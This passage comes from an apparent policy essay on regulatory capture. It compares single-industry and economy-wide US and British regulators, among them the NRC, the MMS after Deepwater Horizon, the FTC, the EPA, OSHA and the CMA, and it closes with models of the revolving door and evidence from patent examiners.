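The best-known case since then is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks, but they agreed to let it run until February 2002. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a large hole in its thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to limit the owner's financial losses. The staff had also calculated that running the plant for a few more weeks would add little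 risk, so some of them may have made an honest mistake.

A similar argument arose in 2019, when the commissioners voted three to two for a weaker version of the rules their staff had proposed after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Critics wanted to require all plants to prepare for the larger floods and earthquakes that newer studies had predicted. The majority thought existing inspections and plant-by-plant reviews were enough.

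The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies that want to build reactors. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its small reactor for the NRC's approval. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the start-up Oklo because it did not include enough safety information. Strictness towards newcomers could be capture of the kind Stigler described, since it protects the owners of existing plants from competition. But the industry's main trade association, which represents those owners, has lobbied for faster approval of new reactors, and this counts against that explanation.

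The NRC seems to have deferred at times to the owners of existing plants, but it would be hard to show strong capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, in which the public would be better off without the regulation. The AEC had a worse record on openness than the NRC, which is some evidence that the split helped. However, new public information laws and a much better organised anti-nuclear movement also made secrecy harder after 1974.

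### Promotion returns to the NRC

In 2024 Congress moved the NRC partway back towards promoting nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act, which only two senators opposed, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The act also cut fees for developers of advanced reactors. In January 2025 the commissioners adopted a mission statement under which the NRC protects the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

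This stops short of the AEC's duty, because a regulator can approve safe reactors quickly without trying to increase their number. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went further by setting a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and directing the NRC to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. It also directed the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits, and finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. A second order issued the same day allowed some test reactors to go ahead with approval from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, instead of an NRC licence.

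The NRC also lost much of its independence from the White House. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules for White House review. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner with years left in his term. Hanson said the president had given no cause.

Reactor developers wanted many of these changes, but so did large majorities in Congress and a president who wanted more electricity. The changes are therefore better evidence of political pressure than of industry capture. Still, politicians took only about a year to add a second purpose to the NRC, which had regulated one industry with one main purpose for almost 50 years, and this weakens the case for a narrow mandate as a safeguard.

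### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 because the government was losing money. The US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had been collecting royalties from companies that extracted oil and gas on federal land. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan recounts how an independent panel accused the survey of costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its 11 regional offices each collected royalties separately, and none treated the work as important. The MMS took over royalty collection for all federal land. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and regulated the safety of their drilling.

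On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest oil spill in American history. About a month later the Interior Department announced it would divide the Minerals Management Service. The department opened a separate revenue office that October. A year later it assigned leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

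The department reasoned that royalties depend on production, which strict safety regulation can delay. Graham and Reilly (2011), the chairs of the presidential commission on the spill, agreed. In *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, they told Congress that demand for revenue and pressure from the industry had often pushed the MMS to put revenue and permits ahead of safety. They pointed out that offshore workers in the United States had a higher reported death rate than those in Britain, Norway, Canada or Australia.

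That comparison is weaker evidence about conflicting duties than it looks. Britain and Norway had separated leasing from safety, but *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) lists a Canadian offshore board among the agencies that do both. The countries' safety rules also differ. Britain, for example, requires companies to make a detailed case that each rig is safe, which the United States did not.

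### Two staffs, 1,000 miles apart

Carrigan disputes the usual explanation in a case study of the MMS. The revenue staff worked in Lakewood, Colorado, and most were accountants, auditors and other business specialists. The offshore staff were mostly engineers, scientists and inspectors based near the Gulf of Mexico. Each group had its own associate director, and only a few senior officials dealt with both. An engineer reviewing a drilling plan in New Orleans would have had little contact with the staff who collected royalties.

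The revenue and offshore staff had too little contact. The revenue staff struggled to get data on oil and gas production because the offshore staff used different systems. Between 1986 and 2009, the GAO wrote 34 reports on the revenue work, only seven on offshore management, and eight on both. Before the spill, bills in Congress to reorganise the agency mostly proposed closer coordination or more outside control, and none would have broken it up. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan concluded that regulation had, if anything, interfered with revenue collection.

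The agency's most notorious scandal also involved the revenue side. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported on a group of about 50 employees who collected royalties in oil and gas instead of money. Nine had taken gifts from companies, including trips and event tickets, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The commission's chief counsel, in a passage that Bud's Offshore Energy reproduces, found no evidence that ethical lapses of this kind played a role in the blowout, although after the spill many people took the scandal as proof that the industry had captured the safety regulator.

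Critics also blamed the fees that helped pay for the MMS. Carrigan and Poole reply that these fees came from leases not yet producing oil or gas. If the agency took an extra year to approve a well, it could collect another year's rent on the lease, so the fees gave it more reason to delay approvals than to rush them.

Carrigan puts more weight on what politicians and voters wanted. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deep-water leases to encourage drilling, and every relevant law it passed over the next 14 years was mainly meant to increase exploration or improve tax collection. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS officials testified at 22 hearings that dealt substantially with regulation, but between 1996 and 2009 they testified at only one, which was mostly about drilling on land. In 1990, Gallup found that almost four times as many Americans put the environment ahead of economic growth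 as put growth first. By early 2010, growth was ahead by 15 percentage points.

People also had some reason to think drilling had become safe. Offshore operations in federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil in the 35 years before 2010, compared with more than 430,000 in the ten years before that. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "today generally don't cause spills".

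### What Carrigan's evidence leaves out

Carrigan makes a good case that revenue collection did not corrupt safety regulation from inside the agency. His argument that Congress would probably have noticed such corruption is less convincing, because Congress held only one hearing on regulation in 14 years. Political demand for revenue could also have reached the safety staff through the agency's director or the interior secretary, even if the offices in New Orleans and Colorado had no contact with each other.

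Carrigan's evidence also does not show that the offshore programme's other combination of duties, leasing the seabed and regulating the companies that leased it, was harmless. He describes these functions as tightly knit, and the department found in 2010 that they were hard to separate. The spill commission concluded that combining them had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and had made the agency easier to pressure (quoted in Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Leasing was closer to promoting the industry than collecting royalties was, because the programme's leaders had to find companies willing to drill. Royalty collectors took money from the industry, which made them partly its opponents.

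Even so, the blowout is hard to trace to either combination. Graham and Reilly blamed it mostly on mistakes by BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. The rig's crew misread a crucial pressure test, and federal regulations didn't specify how to run it or what counted as passing. A regulator that wanted production might leave such a gap, but so might one that didn't understand deep-water drilling. Graham and Reilly found the MMS chronically short of money and technical expertise.

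The agency also relied on the industry for its rules. According to Facing South's *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture* (2011), the spill commission criticised the "dominant role" of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, in developing safety standards. The MMS had worked with the institute on safety management plans since the early 1990s, but regulators made the plans compulsory only after the spill, and even then they adopted the institute's recommended practice. This looks like information capture, which could happen just as easily at an agency whose only duty is safety.

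### Splitting the agency and reuniting it

The breakup changed much less than the announcement suggested. The revenue office was already almost a separate organisation. The leasing and safety bureaus kept the same computer system and stayed in the same New Orleans building, where an official expected staff to "walk down the hall" to settle problems together. A task force listed 49 ways the two bureaus depended on each other and arranged for them to keep cooperating. Congress didn't create the safety agency Graham and Reilly had wanted, whose head would serve a fixed term so that a new president could not simply appoint a replacement.

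Political interest in safety faded quickly as well. By March 2011, respondents to Gallup's poll favored economic growth over the environment by 18 points, a wider margin than before the spill. In January 2012 Obama promised to open more than three-quarters of the country's potential offshore oil and gas resources.

On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, using the same 1950 reorganisation plan that the Obama administration had relied on. In the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argued that the two bureaus had duplicated each other's managers and computer systems, and that companies' operational failures, not the structure of the MMS, had caused the spill. He kept revenue collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest.

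If Carrigan is right, Burgum's order separates the wrong functions. It keeps revenue collection apart from safety, although the two staffs barely affected each other at the MMS, and it reunites leasing with safety, where the same managers may have to choose between them. Better coordination, which Carrigan takes seriously, could still justify the order. For instance, geological studies that help officials decide where to sell leases can also help safety staff supervise the wells.

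The energy lawyer Jim Noe said the merger came from a long-discussed effort to improve efficiency, not from oil industry pressure, according to Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026). The spill commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thought a well-designed agency could still focus on safety. Two senior Democrats asked the GAO to investigate, partly because the administration wanted to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20% while giving the new agency more work. Burgum said he wanted more inspectors and would save money on support staff.

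The new agency took on promotional work within a week, when it published a proposed notice for its first sale of leases for critical minerals on the seabed, as Schuler (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*. In August the department, through the agency, proposed looser requirements for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The merger is not to blame for that proposal, because the Trump administration had already tried once to relax Arctic safety requirements while leasing and safety were still in separate bureaus, according to Anchondo (2026) in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*.

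### Adding an industry or adding a duty to promote

When an agency's mandate expands to cover a second industry, that industry may oppose the first or, as truckers arguably did with the railroads, join it in a wider cartel. A duty to promote the regulated industry adds no potential opponents, and it gives officials their own reason to want what the industry wants, even if nobody lobbies them.

Conflicting duties also make capture harder to identify. Suppose an official postpones a safety rule because it would delay ten new reactors. If the agency's only duty were safety, the official would be failing to do the job, and a critic could reasonably ask whether the industry had influenced the decision. An official at the AEC could answer that the law required the agency to help get reactors built.

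Carrigan's evidence limits this argument. A second duty does little harm if different people carry it out and few managers have to choose between the two. His statistical study of federal agencies did find that regulators with other kinds of duties perform worse on average, but the MMS shows that the details of an agency's organisation matter. The AEC's regulatory staff were also formally separate after 1961, but they depended on the promoters for research, and the same commissioners ruled on both safety and development.

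Second, removing a regulator's duty to promote an industry doesn't remove the political demand for promotion. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was formally a separate agency, but it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The NRC had no such ministry above it, but Congress and the president still pushed it towards promotion. A separate safety agency can at least make this pressure easier to see, because politicians have to publicly change its mission or dismiss its members. At an agency with both duties, a manager can favour production without outsiders noticing.

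The director of the Marine Minerals Administration has until April 2027 to decide who in the agency has authority over safety enforcement. If inspectors report to managers who also sell leases, the agency will have recreated the combination of leasing and safety enforcement, for which Carrigan's study of the MMS offers the least support.

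## Economy-wide agencies: trade, environment and workplace safety

Defenders of broad mandates usually have in mind an agency that covers industries with little in common. The United States has several, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They differ from the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose industries competed for the same freight, and from the Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service, whose mandates were broad because they combined conflicting duties.

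### The statutes of the 1970s

Between 1970 and 1972 Congress rewrote the main laws on air and water pollution and passed the laws that created OSHA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Unlike most older regulators, which oversaw an industry, the new ones oversaw a type of harm, whichever industry caused it. For example, an OSHA limit on a toxic chemical applies to both a tyre factory and a plastics plant.

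These laws were awkward for Stigler's theory because millions of people each got slightly cleaner air while steelworks and power stations paid for it. The laws also didn't fit the usual account of how industries kept control of their regulators, which Bagley calls the "iron triangle". In that account, an industry helps re-elect the members of the subcommittee that oversees its agency, those members pressure the agency, and the rest of Congress doesn't notice. This is much harder to do unnoticed with a pollution law that affects hundreds of industries.

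Wilson's explanation was that a scandal or a determined politician can briefly rouse the public against an organised industry. The public may then lose interest, as Bernstein had warned. Congress tried to guard against this by writing deadlines into the laws and letting citizens sue agencies that missed them.

A law that no single industry could have obtained for itself may still contain clauses that one industry wanted, and defenders of Stigler's theory can point to such favours in these laws. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes how Congress and the EPA came to require scrubbers, which are expensive cleaning equipment, at new coal-fired power stations, even those that burned naturally cleaner western coal. This protected eastern mines, whose dirtier coal would otherwise have lost customers.

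Pesticide regulation is a rare case of the same job moving from a narrow organisation to a broad one. The Agriculture Department decided which pesticides companies could sell until December 1970, when President Nixon moved this work to the new EPA. In 1972 the EPA banned nearly all uses of the insecticide DDT in the United States. Breadth may have helped, since farmers and pesticide makers mattered less to the EPA than to the Agriculture Department. But the move also took pesticide regulation away from a department with a duty to promote farming, and environmental groups had already won a court order that forced the EPA to begin proceedings against DDT.

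### The Federal Trade Commission's first 15 years

Congress created the FTC in 1914 and gave it power over "unfair methods of competition" in most of the economy, without defining the phrase. A Senate committee had considered listing the unfair practices but decided that businesses would invent new ones.

One of the FTC's first large investigations concerned the meatpackers, a handful of companies that dominated the trade. Its report, completed in 1919, recommended that the government take over their stockyards and refrigerated railway cars. The packers and their allies in Congress attacked the commission, and in 1921 Congress gave most of the responsibility for regulating the packers to the Agriculture Department. The FTC still covered most other industries, but none of them had much reason to defend its authority over meat.

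Business gained more influence over the Federal Trade Commission in 1925, when President Coolidge appointed William Humphrey, a former congressman who had lobbied for the lumber industry. His arrival gave the commission a majority that wanted to help business. It began to settle more cases privately in return for a promise to stop the offending practice, and kept complaints secret for longer. It also held more "trade practice conferences", at which the companies in an industry met to write their own rules of fair conduct for the commission to approve. Some of these rules discouraged price-cutting. The historian G. Cullom Davis, whose study of the commission covers 1914 to 1929, called this a transformation of the agency.

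The FTC's broad mandate evidently didn't prevent the change. One appointment changed the majority, and the conferences let each industry negotiate separately with an agency whose mandate was supposed to be too broad for any one industry to dominate it. But the change followed the policy of an openly pro-business president, so it may have been political capture more than industry capture.

### Too many opponents at once

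By the 1960s the FTC had a reputation for timidity. In 1969 a group led by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and a panel of the American Bar Association each published a harsh report on it, and Congress demanded changes. A 1975 law confirmed and strengthened the commission's power to write rules for whole industries. The commission was soon working on rules for funeral homes, used-car dealers, opticians and private vocational schools, while pursuing large competition cases against oil companies and cereal makers.

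The most controversial proposal came in 1978, when FTC staff suggested banning all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell. They also wanted to ban advertising the most sugary foods to older children, and to make companies that advertised other sugary foods pay for health and nutrition messages. Food companies, toy makers, broadcasters and advertising agencies fought the plan together. Even *The Washington Post* accused the commission of trying to be a "national nanny".

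Congress let the FTC's funding lapse in 1980, and the agency closed for a day. That year Congress passed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act, which stopped the FTC from restricting children's advertising on the ground that such advertising was unfair. The act also limited the commission's work on insurance, funeral homes and farm cooperatives, and allowed the two houses of Congress to veto any new FTC rule. In 1981 the commission dropped its proposal to restrict children's advertising.

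Kovacic and Winerman (2015), in *The Federal Trade Commission as an Independent Agency*, conclude from this defeat that agencies should not choose so many politically sensitive targets at once that a "critical mass of opposition" forms. Kovacic is a former chairman of the FTC, and Winerman worked there for more than 31 years.

Suppose a campaign to persuade Congress to cut an agency's powers costs $20 million, and ten industries would each gain $5 million if it succeeded. No industry would pay for the campaign alone, so the agency is fairly safe if it threatens only one at a time. If it threatens all ten in the same year, each can contribute $2 million and expect to come out $3 million ahead. Some industries may leave the others to pay, but the campaign can still go ahead if five contribute $4 million each.

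Industries regulated by the same agency often disagree about a particular rule, as defenders of broad mandates expect, but even industries with nothing else in common can agree that they want a weaker regulator. An agency that regulates only one industry can't make the mistake of offending several at once.

A single industry could also defeat the FTC. In 1981 the FTC adopted a rule that would have made used-car dealers tell buyers about major defects they knew of. The dealers lobbied Congress, which vetoed the rule in 1982 by 69 votes to 27 in the Senate and 286 to 133 in the House. Courts soon found such vetoes unconstitutional, but the rule the FTC issued in 1984 didn't require dealers to disclose known defects. Doctors were less successful. In 1982 the House voted to exempt them and other professionals from much of the FTC's authority, but the Senate refused.

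Congress left the broad mandate itself in place, though business groups have asked it to narrow or repeal the ban on unfair methods of competition. Kovacic and Winerman think legislators find the breadth useful. A member of Congress can demand that the FTC investigate a company that voters dislike, or protect a company from an investigation, and can win votes or donations either way. If Congress exempts one industry, legislators can still offer another exemption later in return for votes or donations, but they would lose that opportunity if they narrowed the law.

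### Who can dismiss the commissioners

The FTC's commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the 1914 law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1933 President Roosevelt fired Humphrey anyway. Humphrey died the next year, but his executor sued for his unpaid salary, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that Roosevelt had broken the law. This ruling in favor of a business-friendly commissioner went on to protect independent regulators for decades.

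Legal protection never made the FTC independent of Congress. Kovacic and Winerman report that senators have regularly reminded nominees that the commission is an "arm of Congress". In 2002 the FTC and the Justice Department agreed on a new way to divide competition cases by industry. The senator who chaired the subcommittee responsible for both agencies' budgets threatened to cut them, and the Justice Department withdrew from the agreement. Commissioners may also hold back because they hope for another political appointment, whether or not they want a job in industry.

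The two former officials see a more general trade-off between breadth and independence. The more a legislature insulates an agency from politics, the narrower the powers it is likely to grant, because few politicians would give people they can't control authority over a large part of the economy.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave none of the reasons the law required, telling them instead that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

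The majority noted that the FTC administers some 80 statutes covering almost every part of the economy, but it based its decision on the type of power the agency uses, not the number of industries it covers. It said that an agency that writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them is using executive power, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who run it. It also argued that officials who are independent of the president often become more subservient to Congress, which fairly describes the FTC in 1980.

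The ruling reaches well beyond the FTC. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the Court had already issued emergency orders letting Trump remove members of three other agencies, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The Federal Reserve may be an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, could stay in office while her case continued, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

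Congress can therefore no longer protect the heads of a new AI regulator from dismissal if the regulator has powers like the FTC's. A broad mandate won't make up for this, and may make matters worse. A president who replaces the FTC's leaders gains influence over how the government applies competition and consumer law to most industries, rather than over the single industry that a narrow agency regulates.

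### Ninety rules, ninety industries

The EPA is a good place to look for information capture because it seems to resist cruder kinds of capture. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) chose it for *Rulemaking in the Shade* partly because experts generally don't think industry wins it over with gifts, cosy relationships or the promise of jobs. This is the research on hazardous air pollutants that Shapiro summarised, and it covered 90 rules, not the 39 he mentions.

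Each rule limited toxic emissions from a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. For existing plants, the law required a limit at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12%. Officials therefore had to find out how much the cleanest plants in each industry emitted and how they kept emissions low, and much of this information belonged to the companies.

Wagner and colleagues had law students classify the contacts that the EPA recorded. Before publishing a proposal, the agency had an average of 178 contacts with outside groups per rule. These included the 84 informal contacts with industry already mentioned, about 86 that came from the EPA's formal requests for data from companies, and nine with state regulators. The EPA started more than a third of the informal written exchanges with industry, so not all of them were attempts at lobbying. One official told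 another researcher that without industry's help the agency would write "rules that are ridiculous".

The public comment period was almost as lopsided. Companies and their trade associations commented on every rule and sent an average of 35 comments on each. Public-interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules and averaged 2.4. The comments on a typical rule raised about 22 issues that the EPA considered significant, and the agency changed the rule in response to about 13 of them. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule, but more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

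These figures don't show how much the changes weakened the rules. The students couldn't reliably tell large changes from small ones, and they often disagreed on some classifications, especially of changes that favoured public-interest groups. The EPA might also have proposed stricter limits than it wanted because it expected to make concessions. Wagner and colleagues doubt this because courts consider each objection separately, so the EPA has to answer every one, even if it has conceded others.

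Environmental groups had far more influence over whether the rules existed. The EPA issued 73% of them under court orders after missing deadlines in the Clean Air Act, and environmental groups probably brought nearly all of those lawsuits. Such a case is cheap and easy to win because the only real question is whether the deadline has passed. Arguing about the details of a rule for coke ovens takes engineers and months of work, and the groups would have had to repeat that work for the rule on boat builders. Lawsuits over the details couldn't make up for the groups' limited influence on them either. In *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, Wagner found that courts had reviewed only 8% of the 90 rules.

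The EPA regulates most of the economy, but it dealt with one industry at a time when regulating toxic emissions, and boat builders had no reason to argue with coke producers. The imbalance resembles the one in the earlier example of an agency with ten industries. Even so, this would probably be weak capture at most by Carpenter and Moss's definition. Before 1990 the federal government hardly regulated toxic emissions from large plants, so even a weakened rule was likely to leave the public better off.

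More recently, the industries have been able to seek the same favour at once. In March 2025 the EPA invited companies to email requests for presidential exemptions from several of its air-toxics rules, and Trump later granted two-year exemptions to coal-fired power stations, chemical plants and others. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Political Appointees Scrambled to Offer Free Pass to Pollute* (2025) cites internal emails as evidence that appointees with ties to industry organised the process. The group campaigns against the exemptions, so it is not a neutral source. But the invitation itself fits the less hopeful version of the precedent argument, in which a concession to one industry encourages others to ask for their own.

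### Business influence in four agencies

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee looked for the same pattern at four federal agencies. They analysed nearly 1,700 comments on 40 rules from 1994 to 2001, ten from each agency. According to Wagner and colleagues, businesses sent more than 57% of these comments, public-interest groups only 6%, and other nongovernmental organisations 22%.

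The Yackees recorded whether each comment asked for more regulation or less, and whether the final rule moved in that direction. Final rules tended to move the way business commenters wanted, but other commenters had no comparable influence. Business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments.

The rules attracted only about 42 comments each, so the result may not apply to famous disputes such as the one over children's advertising. Business comments may also have been more persuasive because they were better, or because the agencies already agreed with them. The Yackees also didn't set out to compare broad agencies with narrow ones. Their findings make it harder to blame the imbalance in the air-toxics rules on something specific to the EPA, but they can't show whether the imbalance would be larger or smaller at a single-industry regulator.

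### Rules that industry fought

Industry sometimes loses badly. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich announced that several workers at a Kentucky plant who had worked with vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, had died of a rare liver cancer. At the time, OSHA allowed up to 500 parts of the gas per million parts of air. By October it had reduced the limit to one part per million.

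The plastics industry said it couldn't meet the new limit, and one study for the industry predicted more than $60 billion in losses and more than a million lost jobs. The industry's trade association sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in January 1975. Companies soon found ways to comply at a small fraction of the predicted cost and went on making more of the plastic.

OSHA had not simply taken the industry's word for what was possible, which is encouraging for anyone worried about information capture. But it had unusual advantages. The cancer was so rare that the deaths were hard to dispute, and unions, which are organised and have their own experts, pushed for a strict limit. OSHA's future didn't depend on plastics, so its broad mandate may also have helped, though it is hard to say how much.

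In November 2000 OSHA issued a much broader rule, on injuries from repetitive movements and heavy lifting, which covered about 100 million workers in most kinds of business. Business groups from across the economy campaigned against it. In March 2001 Congress voted to repeal it, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and 223 to 206 in the House, and President Bush signed the repeal.

The vinyl chloride rule threatened one industry, and the others had little reason to help fight it. The rule on repetitive movements gave nearly every employer the same reason to object. A change of president also mattered in 2001, so the two cases aren't fully comparable. Still, they suggest that a broad agency is safer when it writes rules that affect one industry at a time, even though that industry can then more easily dominate the comments. An AI regulator would face the same choice between rules for a few frontier developers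 and rules for every business that uses their models.

In *Public Interest Regulation*, Croley (2000) examined other cases that are hard to reconcile with the idea that agencies always serve organised interests. In one, the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997 despite strong industry opposition, and the Supreme Court largely upheld its approach in 2001. In another, the Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco, although the Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no authority to do so.

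Croley's third case concerns the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which at the time regulated only national banks. If he is right to include it, an agency doesn't need a broad mandate to serve the wider public. Bagley is much more critical of the office. It depends on fees from the banks it regulates, and banks can choose a different regulator. Bagley thinks it therefore had to make its rules attractive to them, and that it helped allow the reckless lending that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

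### Britain's competition authority

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and enforces competition and consumer law across the British economy. It angered technology companies in April 2023 by blocking Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, though it approved a revised deal that October. A year later the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told investors that regulators, especially competition regulators, would have to take economic growth more seriously.

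On 21 January 2025 the government announced that the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, was leaving. Ministers had wanted someone who shared their emphasis on growth. They appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. At the time, the CMA was preparing to use new powers over the largest technology companies.

The CMA promised faster merger reviews and said it would more often leave global deals to other countries' authorities. In March 2025 it decided that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. The decision pleased both companies, but it followed more than a year of investigation and may have been correct in law. In May the government issued formal guidance for the CMA to put growth and investment at the centre of its work. In October the CMA used new powers to give Google and Apple a special status that allows it to impose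 rules on them. One would not expect this if the technology industry had taken control of the CMA.

The episode is better evidence of political pressure than of industry capture, though the industry may well have encouraged that pressure. It also weakens Smith's argument that a regulator that oversees many industries is beholden to no single ministry. The CMA's work affects companies that deal with many departments, but the business secretary appoints its chair. The CMA's broad mandate may even have attracted the pressure, because a government that wants growth across the economy has more reason to care about the CMA than about a water regulator.

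### Breadth or the type of power

None of these agencies spent decades keeping one industry's prices high, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did for railroads and later for truckers. Industries usually had to bypass the agencies and appeal to Congress or the president to get what they wanted. Defenders of broad mandates can reasonably cite this as evidence, even though the industries often succeeded and continued to supply most of the information behind individual rules.

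But the EPA and OSHA also differ from the railroad commission in the benefits they can give companies. The Interstate Commerce Commission could set minimum prices and refuse certificates to newcomers. The EPA and OSHA can't set an industry's prices and mostly impose costs on it, so a company has less to gain from controlling them than from weakening them. The FTC came closest to helping cartels when it approved industries' own rules in the 1920s, and its mandate was already broad then.

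The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) helps separate these explanations because it regulates only one industry and has no power over electricity prices. There is little evidence that the industry strongly captured it. If a narrow mandate were the main cause of capture, the NRC's record should look more like the railroad commission's than the EPA's, but it doesn't.

The laws of the 1970s brought other advantages. Environmental groups could sue the EPA over missed deadlines, and unions had members whose lives depended on OSHA's limits. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had no ally as strong, which may help explain why it achieved so much less.

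## Whether breadth weakens the revolving door

Defenders of broad mandates can also argue that breadth gives officials more possible employers, so no one company has much to offer them. Officials at a single-industry regulator who want better-paid jobs will often look for them at the companies the agency oversees. If the agency oversees ten industries, most of the possible jobs are outside any one industry. Research on the revolving door doesn't settle whether breadth works this way, but it suggests that officials' job prospects depend more on their skills than on how many industries their agency covers.

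### What a favour is worth

Suppose that favouring a company raises an official's chance of a job there by *p*. Only the increase counts, because the company might have hired the official anyway. Let *V* be how much more the job is worth to the official than staying put, and *c* the harm to the official from getting caught or losing colleagues' respect. The official has a selfish reason to favour the company when *pV* is greater than *c*.

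Suppose a job at an electricity company would be worth an extra $500,000 over an official's career, and overlooking a weak safety plan would raise the chance of getting it by two percentage points. Overlooking the plan is then worth $10,000 to the official. If the official would give up only $5,000 to avoid the risk of punishment and the disapproval of colleagues, the official gains by overlooking it. Now suppose the agency takes on nine more industries, the official works on all ten, and the next job is equally likely to come from any of them. Overlooking the plan might then raise the chance of a job at the electricity company by only 0.2 points. That is worth $1,000, which is less than the $5,000, so the official does better to object.

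The cost may be much lower, however. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. A future job requires no such agreement, because the official and the company both know how the industry has treated helpful officials in the past. If the cost is only $500, even the official with ten industries gains from overlooking the plan.

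The example also assumes that the official works on all ten industries. In an agency with separate departments, an electricity specialist would probably stay in the electricity department, and the extra chance would still be two points. A favour may also impress companies other than the one that receives it. If employers in all ten industries like officials with a reputation for being easy to deal with, overlooking one plan might add 0.2 points in each industry, which again adds up to two.

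### Toughness as a qualification

Companies may instead hire former officials for their expertise, in which case the revolving door can make officials stricter. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) discusses two theories from 1995 that explain why. The economist Che argued that officials who expect employers to pay for expertise have a reason to build it up while in government, which makes them enforce the rules more aggressively. Salant argued that officials may enforce the rules aggressively to show future employers how good they are.

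Toughness then also raises the official's chance of a job. If it raises that chance by *q*, the official gains from a favour only when (*p* − *q*)*V* is greater than *c*. Suppose that exposing the weak safety plan would raise the chance by three points and overlooking it would raise the chance by two. Keeping quiet would then leave the official $5,000 worse off, even if nobody ever found out. A larger pay gap between government and industry would make this official tougher, but it would make an official more lenient if favours improved their chance of a job more than toughness did.

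If spreading an official's job prospects over ten industries reduces the reward for pleasing a company, it should also reduce the reward for impressing one with tough regulation, which complicates the case for broad mandates. Breadth would help the public where favours do more for an official's career than toughness, but it might do harm where the reverse is true.

An official who acts tough to impress future employers may prefer a dramatic case to a dull one that would protect more people. This is still much better than leniency, so it matters which incentive is stronger in practice. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) suggests that this varies from agency to agency.

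### Patent examiners and rating analysts

The best evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. The office sorts applications by technology, then assigns them to examiners more or less at random, so examiners can't easily pick out the strong applications of a firm they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Nearly all of these firms were law firms that file applications for inventors.

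Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher, or 12.6% to 17.6%, for firms that later hired them. The lower estimate comes from comparing each examiner's decisions about a future employer with the same examiner's decisions about other firms, adjusting for each firm's usual success rate, so it can't be due to some examiners being generous to everyone or some firms filing better applications.

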